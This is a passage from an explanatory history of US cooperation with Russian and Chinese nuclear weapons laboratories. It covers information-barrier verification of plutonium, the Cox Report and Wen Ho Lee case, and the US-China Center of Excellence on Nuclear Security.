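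Ryabev's method was quick because he knew the weapons complex well, but it depended on one person's judgment. The American method was slower and, once the meetings began, not much more thorough. By the end of September 1993, Sandia and its partners had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and had dealt with several hundred Russian nuclear specialists. Officials could approve the subject of a project but could not review every conversation at a workshop, so they had to rely on the scientists to know what not to discuss.

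Eager scientists also sometimes went ahead without every approval. In August 1990, Evgeny Avrorin of the Snezhinsk laboratory invited John Shaner of Los Alamos and several Livermore scientists to his closed city, about two weeks before they were due to leave for a conference in Siberia. Shaner said that everyone, including Avrorin, understood there was no time to get all the proper permissions, so they got the most important ones. The National Security Council then demanded a plan for future visits.

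### Visits to closed cities and the substitutes for them

Visits became routine in the 1990s, but the hosts still controlled them closely. Late in the decade, Americans traveling to Sarov took an overnight train from Moscow and gave up their passports at the city limits. They then rode in a van through three rings of fences, each with its own guards. At the hotel, security staff took the guests' laptops and any devices that could transmit, and locked them in a safe. Most meetings took place in the residential part of the city, away from the weapons work. The United States was careful too. Russian scientists did not go behind the fence at Los Alamos until October 1993, for the second series of joint experiments.

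The worst disputes over access concerned the program to secure plutonium and uranium, because as late as 2001 Russia kept Americans out of most of the weapons-complex buildings that needed security upgrades. The Americans wanted to see the work they were paying for, but Russian officials worried about what else visitors might see in buildings where people handled weapon components.

Some work could be done at less sensitive sites. Specialists from the American laboratories and weapons scientists from Snezhinsk held their first meeting on warhead safety in July 1993 at a civilian physics institute in Yekaterinburg. About 30 Russians traveled there to meet six Americans, so the Americans did not need to enter Snezhinsk, a closed city. After the two groups had come to know each other, they held a workshop on hazardous materials in Snezhinsk.

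However, inspectors cannot confirm from a meeting in another city whether a storage container holds plutonium from a weapon. They have to measure its contents, and those measurements are secret.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Under a contract with Los Alamos, engineers at Sarov built such a system for plutonium, called the AVNG. According to *Progress of the AVNG System*, the system's task was to check a sealed AT-400R, a container for storing plutonium. The engineers finished assembling the system in 2009 and demonstrated it to American and Russian observers at Sarov that June.

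The measurement relies on two isotopes, or forms, of plutonium. Plutonium-239 is the main ingredient of a bomb. Plutonium-240 builds up when the fuel stays in a reactor for longer, and weapon designers want little of it because it gives off stray neutrons. The system works as follows:

1. The host places the sealed container in the measuring chamber. Nobody opens it.
2. A germanium detector records the gamma rays coming from the container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the recording shows whether plutonium is present and how much plutonium-240 there is for each gram of plutonium-239.
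3. A second set of detectors, filled with helium-3 gas, counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms often split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons that arrive together indicates the mass of plutonium-240.
4. A computer combines the mass of plutonium-240 with the ratio of the isotopes to calculate the total mass of plutonium.
5. The computer compares each result with a threshold that both countries agreed on in advance.
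6. A display shows a green light for each test the container passes and a red light for each one it fails.

Both detectors can produce classified data, as MacArthur et al. (2001) explain for a similar American system. The gamma-ray recording could reveal the plutonium's exact composition, and the neutron count could reveal its exact mass. In the system described in *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, the detectors and computer therefore sit inside the barrier, which separates them from the display that the inspector sees.

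### Three containers, three results

The AVNG tested for three things, according to *AVNG System Demonstration*: the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms. If the small amounts of other isotopes are ignored, the total mass follows from a short formula:

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 × (1 + 1/ratio)

Suppose the detectors measure 180 grams of plutonium-240 in a container and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The total is 180 × (1 + 1/0.06) grams, or about 3.18 kilograms, so the container passes all three tests. The table compares it with two other invented containers.

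| | Container A | Container B | Container C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-240 (hidden) | 180 grams | 600 grams | 90 grams |
| Ratio of 240 to 239 (hidden) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total plutonium (hidden) | 3.18 kilograms | 3.00 kilograms | 1.59 kilograms |
| Plutonium present? | Green | Green | Green |
| Ratio below 0.1? | Green | Red | Green |
| Mass above 2 kilograms? | Green | Green | Red |

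Container B holds plenty of plutonium, but it looks like material from a power reactor. Container C holds plutonium suitable for weapons, but too little of it. The inspector learns this without seeing the numbers in the first three rows.

Designers must choose the thresholds carefully, because a green light shows the inspector that the mass is above the minimum. The designers of one American system set that minimum at 500 grams. The government had already disclosed that every American pit containing plutonium has at least that much, so a green light revealed nothing new about mass.

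Repeated measurements can leak information even when each one is harmless. An inspector who could change the threshold from 2 kilograms to 3 and then to 4 would soon narrow down an object's mass. A fixed threshold can also leak information when the object's mass is close to it. If the system had a typical random error of 100 grams, an object of 2.05 kilograms would get a green light about 69% of the time, and one of 2.2 kilograms about 98% of the time. An inspector who measured the same object a hundred times could estimate its mass from the share of green lights. The host therefore has to limit the number of measurements as well as what the system displays.

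Secrecy also makes the result less useful to the inspector. A container with 8 kilograms of weapon plutonium would still get the same three green lights after someone removed 5.9 kilograms. The tests also don't show that the plutonium came from a warhead, since a plain lump of the right material would pass. Some American designs added tests of whether the plutonium was in metal form, whether it was symmetrical and how long ago it had been purified. Each extra test makes substitution harder but gives the host another secret to protect.

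Radiation measurements are harder to interpret when the inspector cannot know what is in the container. Neutrons can split more atoms on their way out of a dense piece of plutonium, and surrounding material absorbs gamma rays. An analyst would normally correct for both effects using the object's shape and surroundings, which the host wants to hide. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) surveyed the available methods and examined how accurately each one characterizes an object whose configuration the inspector does not fully know.

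### Who should build the machine?

The host has to be sure that no secret gets out, and the inspector has to be sure that the lights reflect a real measurement, so each side would like to control the equipment. The host may fear that equipment supplied by the inspector has a hidden memory chip that stores the gamma-ray data, while the inspector may fear that equipment supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns every light green. Looking inside during a measurement would settle the inspector's doubts but expose the data.

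In both of the main demonstrations, the host country supplied the measurement system. American specialists showed theirs to a Russian delegation in August 2001, according to the abstract of *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. They measured a classified plutonium item, and the Russians saw only the agreed results. At Sarov in 2009, Russian specialists showed their system to Americans. This arrangement protects the host's secrets well, but it gives the inspector more reason than the host to doubt the results. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* therefore makes the inspector's confidence a separate requirement from the protection of secrets.

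The AVNG's designers offered inspectors several ways to gain that confidence. Inspectors could study how the system was designed and built. They could also use what *AVNG System Demonstration* calls the open mode, in which the system measures a sample of unclassified plutonium and displays everything the detectors record. Inspectors could then compare those readings with the sample's known mass and composition.

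A rigged machine could work properly in the open mode and give false results when the barrier is on, so the inspector also needs to run known samples with the barrier on. Some should be above the thresholds and some below, and the inspector should choose the order at random. If five of ten measurements are of samples that ought to fail, a machine programmed in advance with a fixed list of five red and five green results would have a one in 252 chance of matching the random order.

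Random ordering doesn't help if the machine can recognize the known samples or if an operator can send it a signal. For example, if the samples come in different containers from the secret objects, the machine might distinguish them by how the containers absorb radiation. Inspectors would need to make the samples and objects look alike to the machine and keep the equipment under joint seal between visits.

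The 2009 demonstration ran both modes on several plutonium sources of more than a kilogram each. It showed American observers that a Russian-built machine could measure plutonium while hiding the details. That was a real achievement for two weapons laboratories, but friendly observers were testing known sources at an arranged event, which is easier than inspecting a host with something to hide. Such a demonstration also gives the host much better evidence than it gives the inspector, because the host built the machine.

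### What the two sides learned anyway

Both sides gathered information from the start. Max Fowler of Los Alamos said of his friendship with the Sarov physicist Alexander Pavlovskii that "each of us was trying to get information from the other." The Americans probably had more to gain from an ordinary visit, because Soviet weapons scientists had published so little. Hecker described an enormous imbalance in what the two countries knew about each other's science and admitted that the Americans took a long time to get out of what he called the intelligence mode.

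The Americans learned some things from documents their hosts gave them. When Eilers visited Sarov in October 1990, he brought home a brochure about the laboratory. It clearly confirmed to Irv Lindemuth, a fusion researcher at Los Alamos, that Sarov was working on a fusion method that interested him. A year earlier, a leading Sarov scientist had apparently not been allowed to discuss fusion with Americans at all. The Americans had also learned of a weakness in Soviet drilling during preparations for the 1988 experiment. Soviet officials said they could not drill to the required depth as accurately as the United States wanted, so the Americans brought their own rig.

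The Russians gained practical knowledge about safety, much of which the Americans shared deliberately. Los Alamos specialists had heard that the Russians were struggling to remove explosive from plutonium pits, so at a meeting of the warhead safety program they presented a common solvent that does this much more safely than chipping by hand. The advice was useful because both countries had glued explosive directly to their pits. Although its purpose was safety, the advice also conveyed information about warheads.

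Joint science helped the Russian weapons program less directly. Ryabev said that work on computing, modeling and physics produced nothing that Russia could apply to a warhead, but that it deepened basic understanding and benefited the scientists who maintained the weapons. He meant this as praise, but an American critic could take it as evidence that the United States was helping a rival maintain its arsenal, even without revealing any classified information. Supporters of the program believed that Americans were safer with competent people in charge of Russian warheads. If they were right, this help was not a loss for the United States.

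Russian security officials had complaints as well. Roger Hagengruber, who started Sandia's program, blamed "nuclear tourism", broken promises, and American companies and former officials who tried to profit from the exchanges for encouraging Russia's Federal Security Service to take a harder line. Hagengruber preferred the early years, when the laboratories had more freedom, so he may overstate the harm done by outsiders, but visits with no clear purpose would have given any security service a good reason to object.

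Participants can report more reliably on these open exchanges than on espionage, because a competent spy would have deceived them. Their confidence that the boundaries held is therefore weak evidence that nobody crossed them.

In the clearest case of American technology helping Russian weapon designers, Sarov bought 16 IBM computers and used them together for nuclear weapon calculations, in violation of American export law. Congress threatened to end the cooperative programs in response, and a senior Energy Department official traveled to Sarov but could not resolve the dispute. Hecker then proposed that Sarov move the computers to a building outside the weapons complex, where Russian programmers could use them to work for foreign customers. The two governments agreed in the fall of 1998, and the Energy Department promised $3 million for a new computing center. The move ended the violation,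 but the weapon designers could keep the results of any calculations they had already run.

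## Why did cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories end?

Cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, partly through contact with laboratory scientists. China had obtained some classified warhead information, but no public evidence links it to the exchange program that Washington approved in 1994. Chinese institutes were the first to cancel meetings, in February 1999. The two sides tried to resume cooperation five years later but failed because they disagreed over a few words in a letter.

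Most of the detailed accounts come from Americans who worked on the program and wanted it to continue. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) described it before the scandal, when nobody yet had to defend it. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, wrote the chapter on the exchanges in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the committee's work. Hecker ran Los Alamos for most of the period in which the committee said the lab's security had failed, so he also has a personal stake.

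### Visitors in both directions

A 12-member Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos in July 1978 and asked about nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One member, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with a physicist who later joined Los Alamos, and their friendship gave the laboratory its main contact in China. Americans did not fully understand Yang's ties to the Chinese weapons program until a 2022 obituary described them, including his part in a 1984 nuclear test.

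Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, made a similar mistake at a Washington reception in January 1979. The Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang asked about his interests, and Agnew replied "defense science," not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang later arranged Agnew's 1982 trip to the Lop Nur test site, and Agnew brought home rock cores from there.

Yang also invited the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in June 1990. John Hopkins led the Los Alamos weapons program, and his wife Adele was a chemist there. By Hecker's account, the other three knew nuclear weapons well but worked in foreign intelligence analysis, two at Los Alamos and one as an Energy Department intelligence official. The Chinese hosts knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapons scientists, but still showed the group several other weapons sites. Pan, who wrote the Foreign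 Service Journal's history of these contacts, says that Yang eventually got American scientists and intelligence staff into nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities.

The best-documented intelligence collection during these laboratory visits was therefore American. China wanted similar access in return. In February 1994, General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the Chinese weapons program, and Hu Side of the China Academy of Engineering Physics toured the three American weapons laboratories. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, but the Energy Department refused.

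### Mianyang, October 1994

Hecker and four colleagues went to the academy's main site at Mianyang in the first week of October 1994. The two sides gave talks on subjects such as shock waves, laser fusion and nonproliferation. The Americans found primitive laboratories, some in remote hills where China had moved them for fear of Soviet bombing. Their hosts said China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer before it signed a complete test ban.

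The safety of Chinese warheads was a real concern. In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that the warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that keeps an accidental detonation at one point in the explosive from setting off a significant nuclear explosion. The warheads also seemed to lack the newer explosives that resist fire and impact.

But the tests also had purposes other than safety. On October 7, during the week of the visit, the academy exploded a device at Lop Nur without telling its guests. Hecker cites a 2025 history by Hui Zhang, who found that the test demonstrated key principles for a second generation of warheads and years later helped China put several warheads on one missile. China did not claim to have tested the safer explosives until July 1996.

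The academy gave Hecker a list of topics for joint work that included shock-wave physics, computational physics, laser fusion and the protection of nuclear material. He recommended starting with basic science, as Los Alamos had done in Russia, along with material security, warhead safety and civilian work for weapons scientists.

### The program Washington approved

The State Department had already chosen a narrower plan. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges on arms control and nonproliferation, and left room to add other topics case by case. The approved list covered monitoring technology, atmospheric science, ways to verify a test ban, and the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material. Officials later added export controls. A group from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the White House and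 the arms control agency had to approve each topic.

In Johnston and colleagues, Di Capua describes the security rules. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American travelers and questioned them when they returned. American delegations traveled as a group with their own interpreters, and even members who knew Chinese spoke English. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except for the director's office, which protocol required them to visit. The American embassy in Beijing had to approve every trip.

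The program was tiny compared with the one in Russia. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories, and each country covered its own costs.

Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The Energy Department brought in more of its laboratories, and China added a civilian body, the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which hosted the main event, a 1998 demonstration of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. Hecker dates the demonstration to June, but Di Capua says it opened on July 21, and Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, also expected it in July. The Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the instruments that measured it, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

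Chinese institutes had secrets to protect too. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries study seismic waves from mining explosions, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's test program, declined. According to Prindle, it worried that the data would help outsiders work out the yields of past Chinese tests. The fear was reasonable, given the rock cores Agnew had taken home. By late 1998, though, joint seismic work with the same institute was on the program's agenda.

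### Did tight control cost the Americans their contacts?

Los Alamos could not follow up on the research its scientists had discussed at Mianyang, and Hecker says it lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. He had hoped that success in the permitted areas of cooperation would let the laboratories return to the broader plan.

Prindle's account from the time suggests a more limited loss. The weapons academy was still the main Chinese partner, and its scientists formed the committee that approved Chinese participation. When American specialists held a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, 18 academy employees traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work.

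The Americans kept their contact with the academy but probably lost touch with most of its designers, because few of its employees worked on material security and related matters, as Hu later told Hecker.

The US government had good reasons for the control. It worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department also did not want to appear to support China's weapons work.

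The best argument for keeping the topics narrow was that China was still testing new warheads in 1994, while Russia had stopped. Unclassified work on shock waves or computing could have helped the people designing those warheads. China also had more to learn, since it had conducted about 45 nuclear tests by the time it stopped in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States. Hecker acknowledged this imbalance when he planned new exchanges in 2004, and he wanted strong guidelines for them.

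The first cancellations came less than three years after the first workshops, too soon to tell whether a narrow program could have grown into a broader one.

### What did China obtain?

In 1995 a Chinese source walked into a CIA office in Taiwan and offered secret documents, including a classified Chinese one with information about the W88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, the CIA came to believe that China had sent the source deliberately. Nobody has publicly explained why Chinese intelligence would want to reveal its own success.

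If the document was genuine and included details that were not already public, China had classified information about the W88, but the document does not show where the leak occurred. Many people outside the three laboratories also held warhead secrets, including employees of the Defense Department and its contractors.

The House committee under Representative Christopher Cox began in 1998 by investigating two American satellite companies that had used Chinese rockets. John Spratt, a committee member, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that it turned to nuclear weapons late. The staff learned of the loss of information about the W88 warhead in mid-October, and the committee heard testimony on it at two hearings and had to finish by the end of the year. The report, which all nine members approved, devoted 35 of its roughly 900 pages and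 13 of its 1,886 references to nuclear weapons, according to a count in Johnston and colleagues.

American intelligence agencies assessed the damage themselves, and a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported on the losses in April 1999. The table compares these conclusions with the committee's, drawing on Johnston and colleagues, Hecker and the Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets*.

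| Question | Cox committee | Intelligence agencies and Jeremiah panel |
|---|---|---|
| What did China get? | Classified information on seven warheads, including every one then on American ballistic missiles | Basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W88; no way to tell whether it got blueprints |
| How did China get it? | Espionage, published material and extensive contact with laboratory scientists | Espionage, scientific contacts, publications, press leaks and China's own research, in unknown proportions |
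| How much did it help? | It saved China years of work and would contribute to its next warheads | It probably sped up future development, more by informing Chinese designs than by allowing copies |
| Had it changed China's deployed missiles? | Not yet, but the next mobile missiles would benefit | No evidence of this by 1999 |

The Chinese government denied all the allegations, and the Arms Control Association quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying in May 1999 that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country." The Jeremiah panel's finding of espionage is more credible, partly because the panel was skeptical of the larger claims and recommended keeping scientific contacts with China.

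The Stanford critique showed that the committee had overstated its evidence and made errors. It wrote, for example, that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, when the country had deployed three types. But the critics worked from the unclassified version of the committee's report, so they could not rule out that the secret version contained better evidence. They were also not neutral. Besides Di Capua, they included the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who had close ties to Chinese scientists, and their editor had spent most of his career at Livermore.

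Panofsky also argued that the losses hardly mattered. A responsible designer would not trust a warhead based on stolen information without testing it, and China had agreed to stop testing. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and he thought it unlikely to have more than twice as many within a decade. His reassurance looks weak now because it depended on China keeping a small arsenal. China today has perhaps 600 nuclear weapons and can put several warheads on one missile. This growth does not prove that stolen designs were important, since China did its own tests in the 1990s.

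### The Wen Ho Lee case

The New York Times reported on March 6, 1999 that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, who was born in Taiwan. Prosecutors charged him that December with moving large amounts of restricted weapons data to an insecure computer. They never charged him with giving it to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail.

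Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized when releasing him. The Times later admitted it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker, who calls the security violations "egregious," says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

The case showed that one employee could move a great deal of secret data for years without the laboratory stopping him. It did not explain the W88 leak or show that secrets passed through the exchange program.

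### Does anything link the losses to the exchanges?

The 1994 program could not have been the source of the W88 information, because the CIA had the Chinese document in 1995, a year before the first workshops. The Cox Report itself dated the loss to between 1984 and 1992.

Those years do overlap with the earlier visits, which had fewer controls and no specific focus. The committee also alleged that China stole other warhead information from an American weapons laboratory in the mid-1990s, but it withheld the details because the investigation was still open. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the alleged theft was connected to the exchanges.

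*The Cox Report and the US–China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes and answers the committee's passage about the exchanges. In that passage, the committee mostly described the opportunities that visits gave Chinese scientists to meet Americans outside official sessions and to target people who knew secrets. It also said that Chinese scientists misled the Americans about their aims. The October 1994 test lends this second claim some support, because the hosts had emphasized safety while their academy was developing new warheads.

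Peter Lee's case shows that the risk was real. Lee, a physicist who had worked at American national laboratories, gave China data in 1985 about using lasers to create miniature nuclear explosions. The Cox committee alleged that in 1997 he also passed on classified research about detecting submarines. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes him as part of a "mosaic" approach, in which China pieces together small bits of information from many people. The first incident happened nine years before Washington approved the exchange program, and the magazine's account does not connect the second incident to the program.

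Di Capua responds that the program had elaborate controls and that nobody has shown it helped China's weapons work. The controls count against the suggestion that scientists met without supervision, but they do not prove that everyone followed the rules. An independent review of the travel reports and counterintelligence files would have been better evidence.

The committee said that the government had never weighed the risks of laboratory exchanges against their benefits. Panofsky made the same criticism of the committee in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*. The Jeremiah panel recommended a separate study of the contacts, including their value for safety and nonproliferation. The committee asked government inspectors to report on the risks by July 1, 1999, according to the Acronym Institute, but few exchanges remained by then.

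### How the program stopped

The Cox committee's report came out in classified form on January 3, 1999, and the White House released some of the conclusions that month. In February the Northwest Institute told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait for a better time. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's chief arms control diplomat, canceled a trip to a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official visiting a weapons laboratory would stir up more anger.

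All this happened before the Times article appeared and the committee published its report on May 25. Afterward, American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contacts, and Beijing cut ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The two sides had been planning to improve material accounting at a Chinese fuel plant, practice a test-ban inspection and discuss how to verify a halt in making bomb material.

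### Why the restart failed

In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing, and Hu said he wanted to resume technical cooperation. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, had already written to General Qian to propose this. Qian wanted another letter, stating that the past cooperation "was legal and mutually beneficial."

Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree that the work had been legal, but he could not persuade the rest of the Bush administration to call it mutually beneficial. The Cox Report had convinced officials that the United States could not have gained from it. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

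Hu explained Qian's refusal to Hecker. The Chinese media had spread the committee's charges, and many people believed them. Scientists who had spent their careers building China's bombs and missiles were ridiculed, sometimes by friends and family, for supposedly copying American work. Hu said the affair had hurt him and Qian personally. Chinese leaders honored 23 weapons and missile scientists at a large ceremony in September 1999, which fits Hu's account, although the ceremony also marked the country's approaching fiftieth anniversary.

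The American refusal is hard to justify on the evidence. The United States had learned about Chinese test tunnels, facilities and weapons scientists from the wider laboratory contacts, and it had asked for the 1994 program to serve its own arms control goals. But the two governments had never agreed on a record of what each had gained, so by 2004 the Cox Report influenced what American officials could say about those gains.

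Cooperation with China's civilian institutes resumed, but the weapons academy mostly did not take part. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not put Qian's conditions in writing either. In 2014 Hui Zhang proposed restarting with "less sensitive activities that are identified as mutually beneficial," according to Nextgov.

China's weapons laboratory also worked with Russian weapons laboratories throughout. Hecker and his colleagues found in Russian publications that this work began in 1992. In May 1993 Russian specialists from Snezhinsk went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors useful in weapons research that measure very high pressures. In June 2020 the Chinese laboratory's president sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories with a letter about their continuing cooperation.

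Ending the American program therefore did not isolate Chinese weapons scientists. The Russian publications contain little about nuclear security or export controls, the subjects Washington cared about most. They suggest that the academy mainly wanted weapons-related science. This supports Hecker's view of what would have attracted the academy, but it also helps explain why Washington was reluctant to offer that science.

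### Secrets and methods

Hecker thinks China most wanted to learn what he calls the "how" of American science, such as the habit of checking computer models against experiments, rather than the "what" of particular weapons. He thinks the argument about theft misses this. A country can use a good research system for decades, long after facts about a warhead have gone out of date.

One conversation from 1981 supports him. Fang Yi, a Chinese vice premier, asked Louis Rosen, who ran a large physics accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of its best young scientists abroad each year, for at least a year each, so that they could absorb the environment in which science prospers. Los Alamos took some of them at Fang's request.

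The 1994 program was meant to teach Chinese weapons scientists methods, including how their American counterparts advise the U.S. government on arms control. At the end of the export control workshop, an academy representative told the Americans, "We now have a clear picture" of how the government, laboratories and experts work together. Prindle counted this as a success, because a weapons laboratory that understood export controls could help enforce them.

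Something similar happened in the satellite business after a Chinese rocket failed in 1996 and Western engineers helped investigate the cause. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert who studied the case for Johnston and colleagues, thought the engineers' example of rigorous fault analysis and quality control might help China's missile builders more than the technical information they passed on.

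If Hecker is right, ordinary classification rules don't cover the main transfer of knowledge, because they control only whether a visitor hears a secret. Officials in Washington could approve every topic on a workshop's agenda and still not control this kind of learning.

However, he infers China's aims largely from hindsight, and the Jeremiah panel's findings show that China wanted the "what" as well. The laboratory visits were also a minor route for learning methods compared with American universities, which trained many Chinese scientists, some of whom later joined the weapons academy. Closing the exchange program did little to prevent the academy from developing its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021.

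The dispute returned in December 2025, when two House committees published *Containment Breach*, which accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit US taxpayer-funded research. The House Select Committee on China's summary, *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), counts about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 on department-supported research with ties to Chinese institutions. About half had Chinese authors with links to the military, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*. The subjects included nuclear science, semiconductors and AI.

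Hecker says *Containment Breach* sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report." Like him, the investigators believe that China gains valuable knowledge through open research, without stealing classified documents, but they disagree with him about the remedy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, wants the department to stop funding researchers who allow China to gain knowledge this way (The Washington Times, 2025). Hecker would protect the areas where the United States still leads, but he thinks the country should concentrate on staying ahead.

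The number of joint papers is weak evidence for either position, because it measures how often scientists worked together, not what each side learned. Anyone can read a published paper, but a partner also gains experience from doing the work, which the committee's figures do not capture. Hecker's advice to stay ahead is also incomplete, because officials cannot use it to decide which visits to approve. A joint AI test would raise the same problem, since testers could learn elicitation techniques by watching each other work, even if neither side handed over a secret.

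## What did the US–China Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security change?

The Center of Excellence gave China one of the world's largest schools for people who guard nuclear material. It has outlasted the official American participation that helped create it, because a Chinese agency built and runs it. It is much less clear whether the center made Chinese nuclear sites harder to steal from, because the military sites that hold most of China's bomb material never formally took part, and Americans got no right to inspect the civilian ones.

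Most accounts of the center come from organizations that helped build it or have worked with it. Hui Zhang assessed Chinese nuclear security from outside, though he too wanted the cooperation to grow.

### A return through civilian agencies

In January 2004 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed an agreement to work with China against nuclear terrorism. American weapons scientists hoped it would restore the ties they had lost in 1999. But Hu Side, the former director of China's weapons laboratory, told Hecker that year that government officials would play a key role in any new work. Chinese participants had instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab."

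*Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Arian Pregenzer, 2011) gives a Sandia weapons laboratory scientist's account of what followed. The legal basis for the cooperation was a 1997 agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the partners were civilian. In 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of security equipment at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. This time they also evaluated the protection of two of the institute's facilities and installed a field for testing outdoor sensors. In workshops, specialists studied how to define the attackers a site must be able to stop, how to find its weak points and how to catch staff who steal.

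Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as an unlikely and mostly foreign problem. Persuading them otherwise took several visits and discussion of the September 11 attacks. The 2008 Beijing Olympics then gave the Chinese government a deadline and its own reason to accept help.

Before the Games, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the security of radioactive sources at sites near the venues. A terrorist could use such a source to contaminate a crowd or a building, though not to cause a nuclear explosion. Hecker reports that the work covered 11 facilities at eight sites, with sources totaling 7 million curies. (One curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The teams also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. Pregenzer, who wrote much closer to the event, counts seven sites with upgrades rather than eight. By 2011 the two countries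 were also working to detect radioactive material in cargo at Shanghai and Hong Kong.

### Building the center

The two governments signed the agreement for the center in January 2011, and construction began on October 29, 2013. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Xu Dazhe, who ran the China Atomic Energy Authority, opened it on March 18, 2016. Two weeks later, Xu said the center was largely the outcome of collaboration with the United States, according to *Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016).

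China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), part of the China Atomic Energy Authority, was responsible for constructing the Center of Excellence and also operates and maintains it, according to *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016). The US National Nuclear Security Administration provided measuring equipment, reference materials of known composition and help with writing courses. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* adds that four American laboratories and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency contributed equipment and expertise.

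The American share of the cost is uncertain. An unnamed US official told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States would spend $10 million on a building in Beijing. China was responsible for construction, so the claim is hard to explain unless the official meant the equipment inside.

| Part of the center | What happens there | Known American contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mock nuclear facility | Trainees practice protecting and handling bomb material | Sandia advised on the design, operation and testing of its protection system |
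| Analytical laboratory | Specialists measure uranium and plutonium in samples | Measuring equipment and reference materials |
| Test areas for security equipment | Engineers test sensors and barriers, some under extreme weather | Designers used similar areas at Sandia as their main model |
| Shooting range and simulated bunker | Guards practice responding to an attack | None specified |

The campus covers 8 hectares and includes a dormitory. In *China’s Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*, an International Atomic Energy Agency article, Gaspar describes guards shooting laser pistols at moving targets and climbing wired fences. Other trainees account for mock nuclear material, including the residues left after processing, to confirm that nobody has stolen any.

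By about the beginning of 2020, just under four years after the center opened, more than 3,000 people had completed courses there. Of these, 800 came from abroad and roughly 2,200 were Chinese, including staff from nuclear power plants and law enforcement agencies. In September 2019 SNSTC also became a collaborating center of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the two test radiation detectors and protective equipment together.

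### How the mock facility protected secrets

Sandia's approach to protecting a site compares how long intruders need to reach the material and leave with it to how long guards need to stop them. The site is secure against those intruders if the guards are faster, counting from the moment someone detects the intrusion.

Suppose intruders need 2 minutes to cross the grounds, 5 minutes to break into a vault and 2 minutes to escape, and guards need 8 minutes to arrive after an alarm. If a sensor on the fence detects the intruders, they still need 9 minutes, so the guards catch them. If the first sensor is on the vault door, the intruders need only 7 more minutes and get away. The site can fix this by moving the sensor to the fence, without hiring more guards.

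Anyone can learn this method safely. The sensitive information is the numbers for a real plant, such as how long its doors would hold and how quickly its guards respond, because an attacker would want them. At a mock facility, Chinese and American specialists could do the whole analysis with invented numbers. The Chinese specialists could then repeat it at their own plants without outsiders present.

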